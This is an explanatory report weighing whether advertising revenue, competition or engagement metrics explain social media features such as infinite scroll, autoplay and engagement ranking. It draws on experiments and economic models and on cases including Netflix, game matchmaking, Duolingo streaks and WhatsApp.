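# Was competition or the advertising business model behind social media's harmful design choices, and what does the answer imply for AI assistants?

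## The design choices in dispute and the three explanations for them

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok are free to join, and their owners earn most of their money from advertising. For more than a decade, critics have objected to features that keep people on these platforms longer than many of them want. The objection concerns *engagement*, which is measured use of a product, such as time spent, sessions, clicks, comments or daily returns. A design is *engagement-maximizing* if a company chose it because it raises engagement, whether or not it benefits users.

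People mostly agree that social media companies design their products for engagement, but they disagree about why, and there are three common explanations. The first is advertising, which turns attention into money. The second is competition, because a company that makes its product less engaging loses its users' time to a rival. The third is how the companies run themselves: they test changes against numbers such as clicks and viewing time and keep the changes that raise them. The answer matters for AI assistants, whose makers also compete and measure use. But many of their customers pay by subscription, so whether the same pressures apply (toward flattering the user, for instance) depends on which explanation is right.

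### The features

The dispute is mostly about five features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalised recommendations and visible like counts. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, named the first four in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and repeated them for Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

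An endless feed loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, point out that the bottom of a page used to be a stopping cue, a moment when the reader had to decide whether to go on. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, so the user has to act to stop watching. A push notification appears on the phone while the app is closed and gives the user a reason to open it. A like count shows how many people approved of a post, and whoever wrote the post comes back to check it. In Desmarais's *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm?*, Natasha Schull, a media scholar at New York University, compares social media to slot machines because the rewards are unpredictable and the feedback is fast.

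Ranking by predicted engagement is harder to see and probably matters most. When someone opens the app, software gathers candidate posts, predicts how likely this particular user is to like, share or keep watching each one, and puts the highest scores on top. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains. The software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

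score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The weights affect which posts rank highest. As a hypothetical example, suppose a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.34, so it ranks higher, even though fewer people will like it.

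The large platforms still work this way. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, last updated in June 2026, lists predictions of how long a person will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it or click on it. X (formerly Twitter) released code in January 2026 that also ranks posts by engagement probabilities, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. But few platforms rank by engagement alone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that the full formula often has hundreds of other terms, including scores for post quality. The paper also presents evidence on how much ranking increases use. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and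 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

Desmarais reports that TikTok called the European Commission's findings "categorically false" and pointed to its screen-time controls. The Commission thinks those controls are too easy to dismiss. Its findings against both companies are preliminary, and it has not reached a decision in either case.

### The harms claimed

The most basic complaint is that people use these products more than they want to. Researchers and companies often use the term *problematic use* for use that people report they cannot control and that harms their lives. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, does not list social media addiction. Milder conflicts are common. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with another important goal.

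Lost sleep is one case of the same problem. The European Commission faults both Meta and TikTok for disregarding information about the time minors spend on their apps at night. A different complaint concerns social comparison. Daria Kuss of Nottingham Trent University told Desmarais that research has linked passive scrolling with loneliness and with "upward social comparison", the habit of measuring oneself against people who seem better off. In November 2026 the Commission raised a new complaint in this area with *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, which concerns users who look at videos about sadness or body image and are then shown more and more of them.

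The last complaint is that ranking by engagement amplifies hostile posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which each additional moral-emotional word made a tweet 12% more likely to be shared, and a study in which posts about the opposing political camp got about twice as many shares as posts about the author's own. A formula that favors posts with more predicted shares will tend to rank such posts higher. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

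Yet in the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because it lost some of the benefit of the quality scores included in the normal feed. So there is fairly good evidence against engagement as a ranking signal, but not for the claim that actual feeds are worse than a plain chronological list.

### How much use is unwanted

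In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated the amount of unwanted use. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an Android app that recorded which program was on the screen every five seconds. At the start, participants spent 153 minutes a day on the programs studied, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

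In economics, addiction has two parts. *Habit formation* means that use today raises the desire to use tomorrow. A *self-control problem* means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. The experiment had a randomized treatment for each part.

To detect habit, the researchers paid a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Without habit, use should have returned to its old level as soon as the payments stopped.

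To detect self-control problems, the researchers gave 60% of the participants, chosen independently of the payments, a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most versions the user could not override it immediately. Participants earned nothing by using the tool, but 89% set a limit that would have cut their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests they expected to have trouble limiting their use without it.

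The headline estimate comes from a model fitted to these results. In advance, a person values *x* minutes of use at *u*(*x*). When the time comes, they choose as if the value were *u*(*x*) + *γx*, where *γ* is the strength of temptation. Use also builds a stock of habit, which makes further use more attractive. Next period's stock is a fraction *ρ* of the sum of today's stock and today's use, or *s*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ). Allcott and colleagues estimated both forces and then set *γ* to zero, which cut use in the model by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This reduction is larger than the 22 minutes saved by the limits because less use also weakens habit over time.

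That 31% describes people who volunteered for a study early in the pandemic. The surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The total includes web browsers, though much browsing is not social media, and participants spent about half of the time the limits saved on other apps on the same phone. On the other hand, the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American population, and the model leaves out how one person's use draws in their friends. The effect also varied widely among participants. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The study covered only adults and predates much of the growth of short video, so it would be a mistake to apply the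 31% to teenagers on TikTok today.

The experiment also did not vary the design of any app. Some of the temptation would presumably exist on a plain list of friends' photographs, and the experiment does not show how much the five features add. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which users would rather do without if they could choose in advance, from merely engaging ones, which they would happily keep. Both kinds raise time spent, so a company that looks only at time spent cannot tell which kind it has built.

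People can also overuse a product they value. The brief puts the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of individual platforms' value to their American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

The size of the effect on mental health remains in dispute. In the experiment, people paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Two other experiments also found small gains, averaging 0.09 for people who left Facebook for four weeks and about 0.05 for people who left Facebook or Instagram for five weeks. Bhargava and Velasquez think the harm is much more serious and cite studies that link social media addiction to depression, poor sleep and suicidal thoughts.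 They concede that many of these studies are correlational and that unhappiness may lead people to social media rather than result from it, but they argue that longitudinal and experimental work supports the view that social media causes the harm.

Studies in which adults quit for a few weeks cannot show what years of use do to a fourteen-year-old, and a small average effect may hide serious harm to a minority. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026, while Meta maintains that the litigation "oversimplifies" youth mental health, as The Markup's *'We're basically pushers'* reports. This report can examine why companies made these design choices before the dispute over harm is settled, because there is decent evidence that many people use these products more than they want to.

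### Three counterfactual questions

Each explanation amounts to a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

*Would the design exist without advertising?* A platform's advertising revenue depends on how long people stay, the price of each ad, and the *ad load*, the share of what a user sees that is advertising. At a given price and ad load, the platform can sell more ads when people stay longer. The extra money from one more minute is the *marginal revenue of time*. Under a flat subscription, that minute brings in nothing directly. This is why Bhargava and Velasquez hold the advertising model responsible, and why Schull and the cognitive scientist Christian Montag recommend subscriptions. But a subscription company still wants high *retention*, the share of users who keep returning, and low *churn*, the share who leave. If heavy users are less likely to cancel,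 the company still has some incentive to keep people on the platform longer.

*Would it exist without rivals?* Competition could make harmful design choices more or less likely. A company can gain users' time from sleep, work or television, or from rival apps, which economists call *business stealing*. If most of the gains come from rivals, each company may feel that it has to match the others' features, even if all of them would prefer that none had those features. A monopolist would not face that pressure, but Allcott and colleagues note that having few social networks could also weaken the incentive to compete on things that benefit users.

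*Would it exist with a different metric?* Companies choose between versions of a feature with an *A/B test*, in which they give two random groups of users different versions and compare what the groups do. Cunningham and colleagues say that the tests that decide whether a feature launches typically run for one or two weeks. That is too short to measure satisfaction or loyalty over several years, so the company uses a *proxy metric*, a number it can measure quickly in place of what it wants. YouTube changed its proxy in 2012, when it began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Under this explanation, a company can make harmful design choices without intending harm. Schull told Desmarais that if asked whether they design to addict people, the companies would say they design "to optimise engagement", and she thinks they probably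 did not set out to create addictions.

The three can work together. Suppose a team at a video app is testing autoplay. Each added minute of viewing brings in advertising revenue. A rival already has autoplay, so the app could lose users by waiting. The A/B test then shows that users with autoplay watch more, and the team ships it instead of the other changes it tried that month.

This makes blame hard to assign, and the proposed remedies reflect the confusion. In the November case, the European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). That would change the metric but leave both the advertising and the rivals in place. Yet a Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping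 users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). If the business model is the cause, TikTok will have a strong incentive to find another metric that closely tracks viewing time.

Counterfactual tests can also mislead. If advertising and competition would each have been enough to produce autoplay, removing either one would leave autoplay in place, which could wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The metric is also partly a product of the other two, since a company that sells ads has a reason to measure time spent. The most informative cases are therefore products that lack only one of the suspected causes, such as a service that carries no advertising but still has rivals and runs A/B tests.

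## How advertising turns attention into revenue

An ad-funded platform's revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = users × time per user × ads per minute × price per ad

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula in which the number of ads and their price vary from user to user. It also adds subscription revenue, the fee times the number of subscribers. Time appears only in the advertising part. Advertisers supplied "substantially all" of Meta's revenue in 2024, according to the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit that 29 states brought against the company.

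### What one more minute earns

Advertisers paid about $6.72 per thousand ad views on Facebook in the US in 2022, according to *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). The paper's data also imply that the desktop users in the study saw around 0.6 ads a minute. At those rates, one more minute of use earns Facebook roughly 0.6 × $0.00672, or 0.4 cents. If 100 million people each stayed one minute longer every day, the company would earn almost $150 million more a year, as long as the extra ads did not push down the price.

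For a service that charges $5 a month and carries no ads, the extra minute adds to server costs and can raise revenue only by keeping subscribers from canceling. Suppose 5% of subscribers cancel each month, so that the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $100. If one more minute a day cut the cancellation rate to 4.9%, the average subscriber would stay for 20.4 months and pay about $102. The additional $2, spread over roughly 612 extra minutes, comes to 0.33 cents a minute.

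The ad-funded service also earns more when fewer users cancel. If its average user spends 15 minutes a day on it, each month of membership brings in about $1.80, and the same change in cancellations is worth 0.12 cents per extra minute.

| Gain from one extra minute | Ad-funded service | $5-a-month service |
|---|---|---|
| From showing more ads | 0.40 cents | 0 |
| From users staying longer as members | 0.12 cents | 0.33 cents |
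| Total | 0.52 cents | 0.33 cents |

The second row depends entirely on the effect on cancellations, which is invented. If extra minutes do not affect cancellations, the flat-fee service has no reason to seek them. But the example shows that a flat fee can preserve much of the motive to increase use, partly because a paying subscriber may be worth more per month than someone who looks at ads.

Heavy users may renew more often simply because they like the service, in which case pushing other people to use it more would not make them renew. Some kinds of use may also drive people away. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation that called problematic use "a driver of churn". Teenagers who said that Instagram interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company that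 cares about retention should want people to use its product regularly without coming to resent it. An ad-funded company has the same reason for restraint, but it also earns money from the time people spend on the product before they leave.

### How addictive would an ad-funded platform choose to be?

The formula treats time as something a platform can raise at no cost. In reality, a more addictive product also puts some people off. Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, models this trade-off. (This is Hemant Bhargava of the University of California, Davis, and not the co-author of *Ethics of the Attention Economy*.)

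In the model, a platform can attract attention with better content, *Q*, which costs it *cQ*², or with more addictive design, *a*. The scale for *a* starts at the point where a further increase begins to bother some users, so harmless improvements such as showing tennis fans more tennis do not count. Users differ in a trait *x* that runs from 0 to 1, and the benefit of joining a free platform is

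*Q* − *δa*(*x* − *κ*)

Users with *x* below *κ* get more out of a more addictive platform, at least as they see it. Everyone else gets less, and *δ* measures how quickly their benefit falls. People join if the benefit is positive, so the share who join is *κ* + *Q*/(*δa*), up to a maximum of 1. Advertising revenue per user is *μe*^(−*λ*/*a*), which rises with *a* toward a ceiling of *μ*. A higher *λ* means that the platform needs more addictive design to get near the ceiling. The platform therefore chooses *a* to maximise

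*μe*^(−*λ*/*a*) × (*κ* + *Q*/(*δa*)) − *cQ*²

The solution depends on the quality of the content:

- If the content is poor (*Q* at or below *λδκ*), the platform gives up on most users who dislike addictive design and makes *a* as high as the law or other limits allow.
- If the content is middling (*Q* between *λδκ* and *λδ*), the best choice is *a* = *λQ*/(*Q* − *λδκ*), which falls as the content improves. Better content makes it worthwhile to attract more of the people who dislike addictive design.
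- If the content is good (*Q* at or above *λδ*), everyone joins, and the platform sets *a* = *Q*/(*δ*(1 − *κ*)), the highest level at which nobody leaves. This rises as the content improves.

For instance, if *λ* and *δ* are both 1 and *κ* is 0.2, the platform chooses an *a* of 1.67 when *Q* is 0.5, 1.25 when *Q* is 1, and 2.5 when *Q* is 2. So a platform with good content can still be harmful, because once everyone uses it, better content lets it choose a higher *a*. For some parameter values, the ad-funded monopolist spends more on content than one that charges a fee, so advertising does not necessarily lead a platform to neglect content.

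Bhargava then adds a rival that has the same content, charges a fee and sets *a* to zero. If the content is good enough for the two to compete, the rival wins half of the people who dislike addictive design, and the ad-funded platform sets *a* to *λ*(1 + *κ*)/(1 − *κ*), which is 1.5 in the example. Bhargava concludes that competition makes the ad-funded platform less addictive, but the paper's formulas support this only when *Q* is above *λδ*(1 + *κ*). The rival lowers *a* from 2.5 to 1.5 when *Q* is 2, but raises it from 1.25 to 1.5 when *Q* is 1, because many of the users who dislike addictive design have left and the platform has less reason to hold back. The rival also struggles if people prefer the platform with the most users, since the free platform starts with more.

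The larger problem is that the model assumes the fee-charging platform is benign. The platform doesn't depend on renewals, and it never gets to choose *a*, how addictive its product is. If it could, it might not choose zero, because users below *κ* would pay more for a more addictive product. The model helps explain how addictive an ad-funded platform would make its product and what would limit that, but it cannot show that charging users would solve the problem.

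### Ads that mislead buyers

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) also finds that users do worse under advertising, but for a different reason: the ads persuade some of them to buy things they will not like.

In the model, a platform shows users a mixture of entertainment and ads for one company's product. The product suits only some users, and an ad gives each viewer a favourable or unfavourable impression of it. Favourable impressions are more common among people whom the product suits, so ads are informative. But some viewers get a favourable impression of a product that does not suit them. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it.

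In the paper's illustrative example, the product suits half of all users. The ad leaves a favourable impression on 70% of the users it suits and 30% of the others, but naive users believe that it never leaves a favourable impression on the others. By Bayes' rule, a sophisticated user puts the chance that the product suits them at 70% after a favourable impression and 30% after an unfavourable one. Half of viewers get each impression, so the average belief stays at 50%. A naive user's belief rises from 50% to 100% after a favourable impression but falls only to 23% after an unfavourable one, so the average rises to about 62%.

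Purchases rise linearly with this belief. Ads therefore don't change sophisticated users' total purchases, though they help the right people buy, but they do increase naive users' purchases. The company will pay the platform only for that increase. Naive users also tolerate more ads because they overestimate how informative the ads are.

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a platform charges a subscription if ads are not very misleading. If they are misleading enough, it switches to advertising and shows so many ads that sophisticated users leave. Sophisticated and naive users are then both worse off than if the platform did not exist. Naive users buy too much of the advertised product, and their inflated demand lets the company selling it raise the price for everyone. If the platform can offer several plans, sophisticated users pay for a version with few or no ads, but the product's price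 still goes up. More platforms or advertisers do not reliably fix this, because ads make buyers see identical products as different, which weakens price competition.

Even with subscriptions, users in the basic version of this model end up no better off than they would be without the platform, because it charges them exactly what its entertainment is worth to them.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone who joins the platform spends the same fixed amount of time there. The platform decides how much of that time goes to ads but can't make people stay longer. Their argument against advertising therefore applies even to a platform with no addictive features, but it gives no reason to think that advertising produces those features.

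The evidence on whether users would be better off without ads is mixed. For nine years, Facebook showed a random group of users no ads in their feeds. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53,083 people with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook. This does not refute the model, since naive users would not blame Facebook for a disappointing purchase. In simulations by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (the 2026 paper), users do better under advertising than under subscriptions, because they mind ads much less than they mind paying. But those simulations hold content quality fixed, so they don't account for the complaint that advertising makes content worse.

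### Does harmful content earn more?

An incentive to increase the time people spend on a platform is dangerous only if harmful things increase that time. The economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán explains in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that this is plausible because people react more strongly to negative events and emotions, so they may engage more with posts they find unpleasant.

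Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in the 2025 toxic-content paper without needing the platforms' cooperation. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, who installed an extension in their desktop browsers. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 of them, chosen at random. It scored each piece of text with a machine-learning model and hid anything above 0.3, a score that roughly means three in ten people would call the text toxic. This removed about 7% of the text on the three sites, usually before the user could see it.

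Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7%. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, although people opened it less often. Users saw 2.3 fewer ads a day on Facebook (27%) and 0.5 fewer on Twitter (6%). These figures count all the ads that the platforms supplied, including the very few that the extension hid, so the drop reflects a change in behavior. At 2022 prices, the missing Facebook ads were worth about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.60 a year.

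Hiding 7% of any feed might make it less engaging, whether or not the posts were toxic, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that time spent on Facebook did not change when other researchers reduced the amount of like-minded content there. In their separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones, but not for posts that merely contained swearing.

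The participants were desktop users who agreed to install an extension, and six weeks is a short period, so the exact percentages may not apply to people on their phones. I still expect the basic result to hold, because the two experiments used different methods and found effects in the same direction.

The experiment also shows that advertising and competition are hard to separate. People whose feeds had toxic posts removed spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit. A platform that removed toxic posts while its rivals did not could therefore lose both advertising revenue and users' time to them.

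### When advertising restrains platforms

Advertisers do not want their brands next to racist abuse, and a platform that depends on them has to take that into account to some extent. Bhargava cites a theoretical model by Liu and colleagues in which pressure from advertisers does more than subscription fees to make platforms invest in content moderation. If the model is right, switching to subscriptions could make some content worse.

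If hiding toxic posts reduced Facebook's ad views by 27%, its ad prices would have to rise by 37% to make up for the loss. Twitter's would have to rise by only about 6%. Nobody has reliably measured how much more advertisers would pay for a cleaner site, but Twitter's experience suggests that their objections may not last. Many advertisers raised concerns after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The average price of a thousand ad views fell from about $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Many other things changed at Twitter in those years, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

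Advertisers object to particular kinds of content, but they have much less reason to object to autoplay or an endless feed of harmless videos, which give them more chances to show ads. Their pressure might reduce hate speech without reducing excessive use.

The other restraint is that people dislike ads. The best evidence comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service that was free with ads or $4.99 a month without them. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Pandora randomly assigned some of them to nine levels of advertising, which resulted in 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour. By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or leaving Pandora altogether, rather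 than listening for less time on the days they used it.

After a month or two, the response to extra ads was only a third of its eventual size, so a typical short A/B test would have greatly underestimated how much they reduced listening. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) found a similarly slow response in a second Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, where listening took over a year to settle at its new level.

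But even the long-run drop in listening was small compared with the increase in ads. Ordinary listeners heard about 3.6 ads an hour, so one more an hour was a 28% increase. After allowing for the lost listening, Pandora could still play about 25% more ads. Facebook users seem similarly tolerant. In the 2026 paper on ad loads, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid 82% of the ads that some users would have seen, and those users spent only 6% more time on the site.

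One reason platforms don't show far more ads is that they can run out of advertisers. Pandora filled only around 70% of its available ad slots. Its heaviest listeners often used up the ads aimed at them, because advertisers limited how many times one person could hear the same ad in a day or week. The formula at the start values every minute equally, but on a service like Pandora, the fifth hour of someone's day may earn much less than the first, which would weaken the motive to keep the heaviest users hooked.

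People's dislike of ads also does little to discourage addictive design. It limits how many ads a platform can show per minute, which gives the platform more reason to increase the time people spend on it.

Pandora also gives reason to doubt that subscription companies need heavy use. Listeners who heard more ads listened less but were slightly more likely to subscribe. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of paying subscribers by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening altogether by 0.34 points. Some people will pay to escape an irritating free version, though Goli and colleagues note that listening might also build a habit that later makes people willing to pay.

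### Why removing ads might not remove the design

Advertising clearly gives platforms a motive to increase time spent, and the toxic-content experiment shows that at least one kind of harmful content does increase it. But this evidence does not show what the same platforms would look like if they had never sold ads. The experiments that removed ads from Facebook do not test this either, because they removed ads only for some people while the company still depended on advertising revenue. Those people still had a feed that Facebook had built for an ad-funded business.

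Some harmful features could also be profitable under either model. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes Akerlof, Holden and Thornton's model of "bad networks", which concerns visible likes and follower counts. In the model, a few people join a platform to gain status, and others then join to avoid being left out, even though they would prefer that the platform did not exist. Making status more visible intensifies the contest, which makes users worse off but can also make the network larger. Instagram experimented with hiding like counts between 2019 and 2021 and eventually made hiding them optional. An ad-funded company profits from a larger network because it can show ads to more people, but a company that charged every member $5 a month would have much the same reason to keep the counts.

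## Engagement design in products without advertising

Netflix shows that a company can build autoplay, one of the disputed features, without selling ads. It launched the feature as "post-play" in August 2012, as The Next Web's *Netflix introduces post-play feature to keep you watching TV for hours* (2012) reported. Netflix relied on subscriptions until late 2022, when it introduced a cheaper plan with advertising. Engadget's *Netflix 'post-play' feature that automatically jumps to the next episode* (2014) describes an off switch that Netflix added after the launch. Autoplay stayed on by default, though after a couple of episodes Netflix asked viewers to confirm that they wanted to continue.

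### What Netflix earns from another episode

*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how Netflix judged changes to its recommendations when its revenue came "exclusively" from monthly fees. Members could cancel at any time, so the main goal was to keep them subscribed. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought recommendations and personalisation saved the company more than $1 billion a year, largely by reducing cancellations.

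But changes in retention are hard to detect. Most Netflix members already stayed, so even a very good change might raise the share who stayed by only 0.1 percentage points. If half of the members in a test stay, Netflix needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference that small. Viewing time was easier to move and correlated strongly with retention, so Netflix used both. Its A/B tests usually ran for two to six months, compared with the week or two typical on social media.

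Gomez-Uribe and Hunt add that more of their successful tests raised total viewing alone than raised both viewing and retention. An ad-funded company could have sold ads during all those extra hours. Netflix earned no detectable revenue from them, but still treated more viewing as a sign of a better product.

In a 2024 speech, Netflix's co-chief executive Greg Peters gave two more reasons to want viewing time: people who watch more are more likely to recommend Netflix to friends, and they value it more highly. Valuing it more presumably makes it easier for Netflix to raise the price. These patterns, like the link between viewing and retention, may simply reflect how much people already like Netflix.

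### Turning autoplay off

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested how much autoplay adds to viewing time. The researchers recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. A randomly chosen half turned it off for 10 to 17 days in summer 2023. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants requested their viewing records from Netflix. The records also covered the previous six months. Before the experiment, participants had been watching about 50 minutes a day.

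Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the control group. Sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter, and gaps between videos within a session were about 24 seconds longer. The time between sessions did not change significantly. This is consistent with autoplay working by removing a stopping cue, since turning it off affected when people stopped but not how often they started.

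The 21 minutes is the difference between two increases. Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because they knew that researchers were studying their viewing. The 164 earlier periods used for comparison overlapped, and six months contains only about 16 separate periods of 11 days. The records also count video that plays while the viewer is asleep. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, so autoplay may have added some hours that nobody watched.

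It is also unclear how much of the extra viewing was unwanted. Before the study, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% did not like content to play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and a third planned to leave it off. In a survey of 120 American users of ad-funded YouTube, *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) found that autoplay and recommendations were the main things that undermined users' sense of control. This might mean that autoplay is worse on YouTube, but the two studies used different questions.

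Netflix already had some advertising revenue by the time of the experiment, according to its *Q2 23 Shareholder Letter* (2023). The experiment therefore measures autoplay's effects, but the evidence that a company without ads wanted the feature comes from its launch in 2012.

### When extra use cost Netflix money

Netflix treated its heaviest users very differently when it rented DVDs by mail. Members paid a flat monthly fee, and each disc cost the company 78 cents in postage, according to FindLaw. A member who paid $17.99 and rented 22 discs in a month cost Netflix $17.16 in postage, which left 83 cents for everything else.

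When films were in short supply, Netflix sometimes sent them sooner to customers who rented less. The Los Angeles Times' *Netflix Settlement Gets Poor Reviews* reports that Netflix admitted this, while denying wrongdoing, when it settled a class action that customers had filed in 2004. According to CBS News, the complaint said infrequent renters were the most profitable.

A flat fee can lead a company to either discourage or encourage heavy use. Netflix slowed down service for its heaviest users when extra use cost it more, but after streaming made another episode very cheap to provide, it began starting the next one automatically. The product changed along with the cost, but the source of revenue did not, so knowing only that a company sells subscriptions does little to help us predict how it will treat heavy use.

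### Games and random rewards

Many video games are free to play and earn money by selling items, so more play gives the company more chances to make a sale. Some sell loot boxes, whose contents the player discovers only after paying. Critics compare these unpredictable rewards to slot machines, and companies can profit from them without advertisers by selling them directly to players.

Games can also keep people playing in less visible ways. Online games usually match players of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), a paper written mostly by staff at the games company Electronic Arts, proposed matching players to reduce quitting instead. In data from one of the company's games, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for at least a week. The figure was about 2.7% among players who had lost two and then won, and higher, at 3.7%, among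 those who had won all three.

The proposed system predicts how likely each player is to quit after facing each possible opponent, then chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total risk. In the simplest version, only the result of the next match matters. If *c* is the chance of quitting after a given result, fair matches are best when

*c*(win) + *c*(loss) > 2 × *c*(draw)

When the inequality is reversed, fair matches are the worst choice, because they produce the most draws. (This assumes that evenly matched players draw more often. In the game that Chen and colleagues studied, about 20% of matches were draws whatever the gap in skill.)

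They tested the full system in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. With 200 to 500 players waiting, about 0.7% more of them per round played again within eight hours than with fair matching. With 100 players waiting, slightly fewer did. The paper notes that a company could set playing time or spending as the goal instead of retention. The research shows that a company selling games and items had reason to study whether to give up fair matches to keep people playing, though it doesn't show that Electronic Arts ever used the system.

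### Streaks and subscriptions

Duolingo, a language-learning app, counts how many days in a row someone has completed a lesson and sends reminders to people who might break their streak. Most of its revenue comes from subscriptions, but its free version carries ads, so it is an imperfect example of a product without advertising. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 58.7 million daily users and 12.7 million paying subscribers, according to Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo*. Free users who come back every day give the company more chances to sell them a subscription, and subscribers who keep coming back have more reason to renew. Management attributed part of that quarter's user growth to a one-time "Streak Revival" campaign.

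A streak rewards daily visits, however short, which suits a company that earns more from subscription renewals than from time spent in the app. But Snapchat, which relies on advertising, also has streaks, so a company's use of them doesn't indicate its business model.

Streaks may also be good for people who want to study every day and struggle to do it. They become a problem when people keep them going without learning much. Someone who repeats an easy lesson at 11:55 p.m. to save a 300-day streak counts as a daily user but has learned very little.

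Dating apps have a sharper conflict of interest because they sell subscriptions and extras such as greater visibility, and a user who finds a partner has little reason to keep paying. An app could therefore earn more by making the search last longer, although success stories also attract new users. This incentive does not show that any dating app holds back good matches.

### WhatsApp's years without ads

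WhatsApp is the best example for people who blame advertising. Jan Koum and Brian Acton launched it in 2009 after leaving Yahoo, and they resisted ads (Fortune, 2025). By early 2014 it had nearly 450 million users and charged 99 cents a year after a free first year, according to Scientific American's *Do Words Match Deeds for WhatsApp CEO?*. The fee was the same however many messages a user sent. The app had no endless feed, autoplaying videos or public like counts.

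In a 2012 post that Gruber (2025) quotes, Koum wrote that at every company that sells ads, a significant portion of the engineers spend their days "tuning data mining" and collecting personal data. His complaint was more about data and interruptions than the time people spend on a product, but it supports the idea that a company's source of revenue affects what its engineers work on.

The kind of product may explain design choices as much as the revenue model does. People open a messaging app to reach someone they know, and they can stop when the conversation ends. The app does not have to select from thousands of posts by strangers, so it needs ranking much less. Messages from friends also generate plenty of notifications, so the company does not have to invent reasons to send them.

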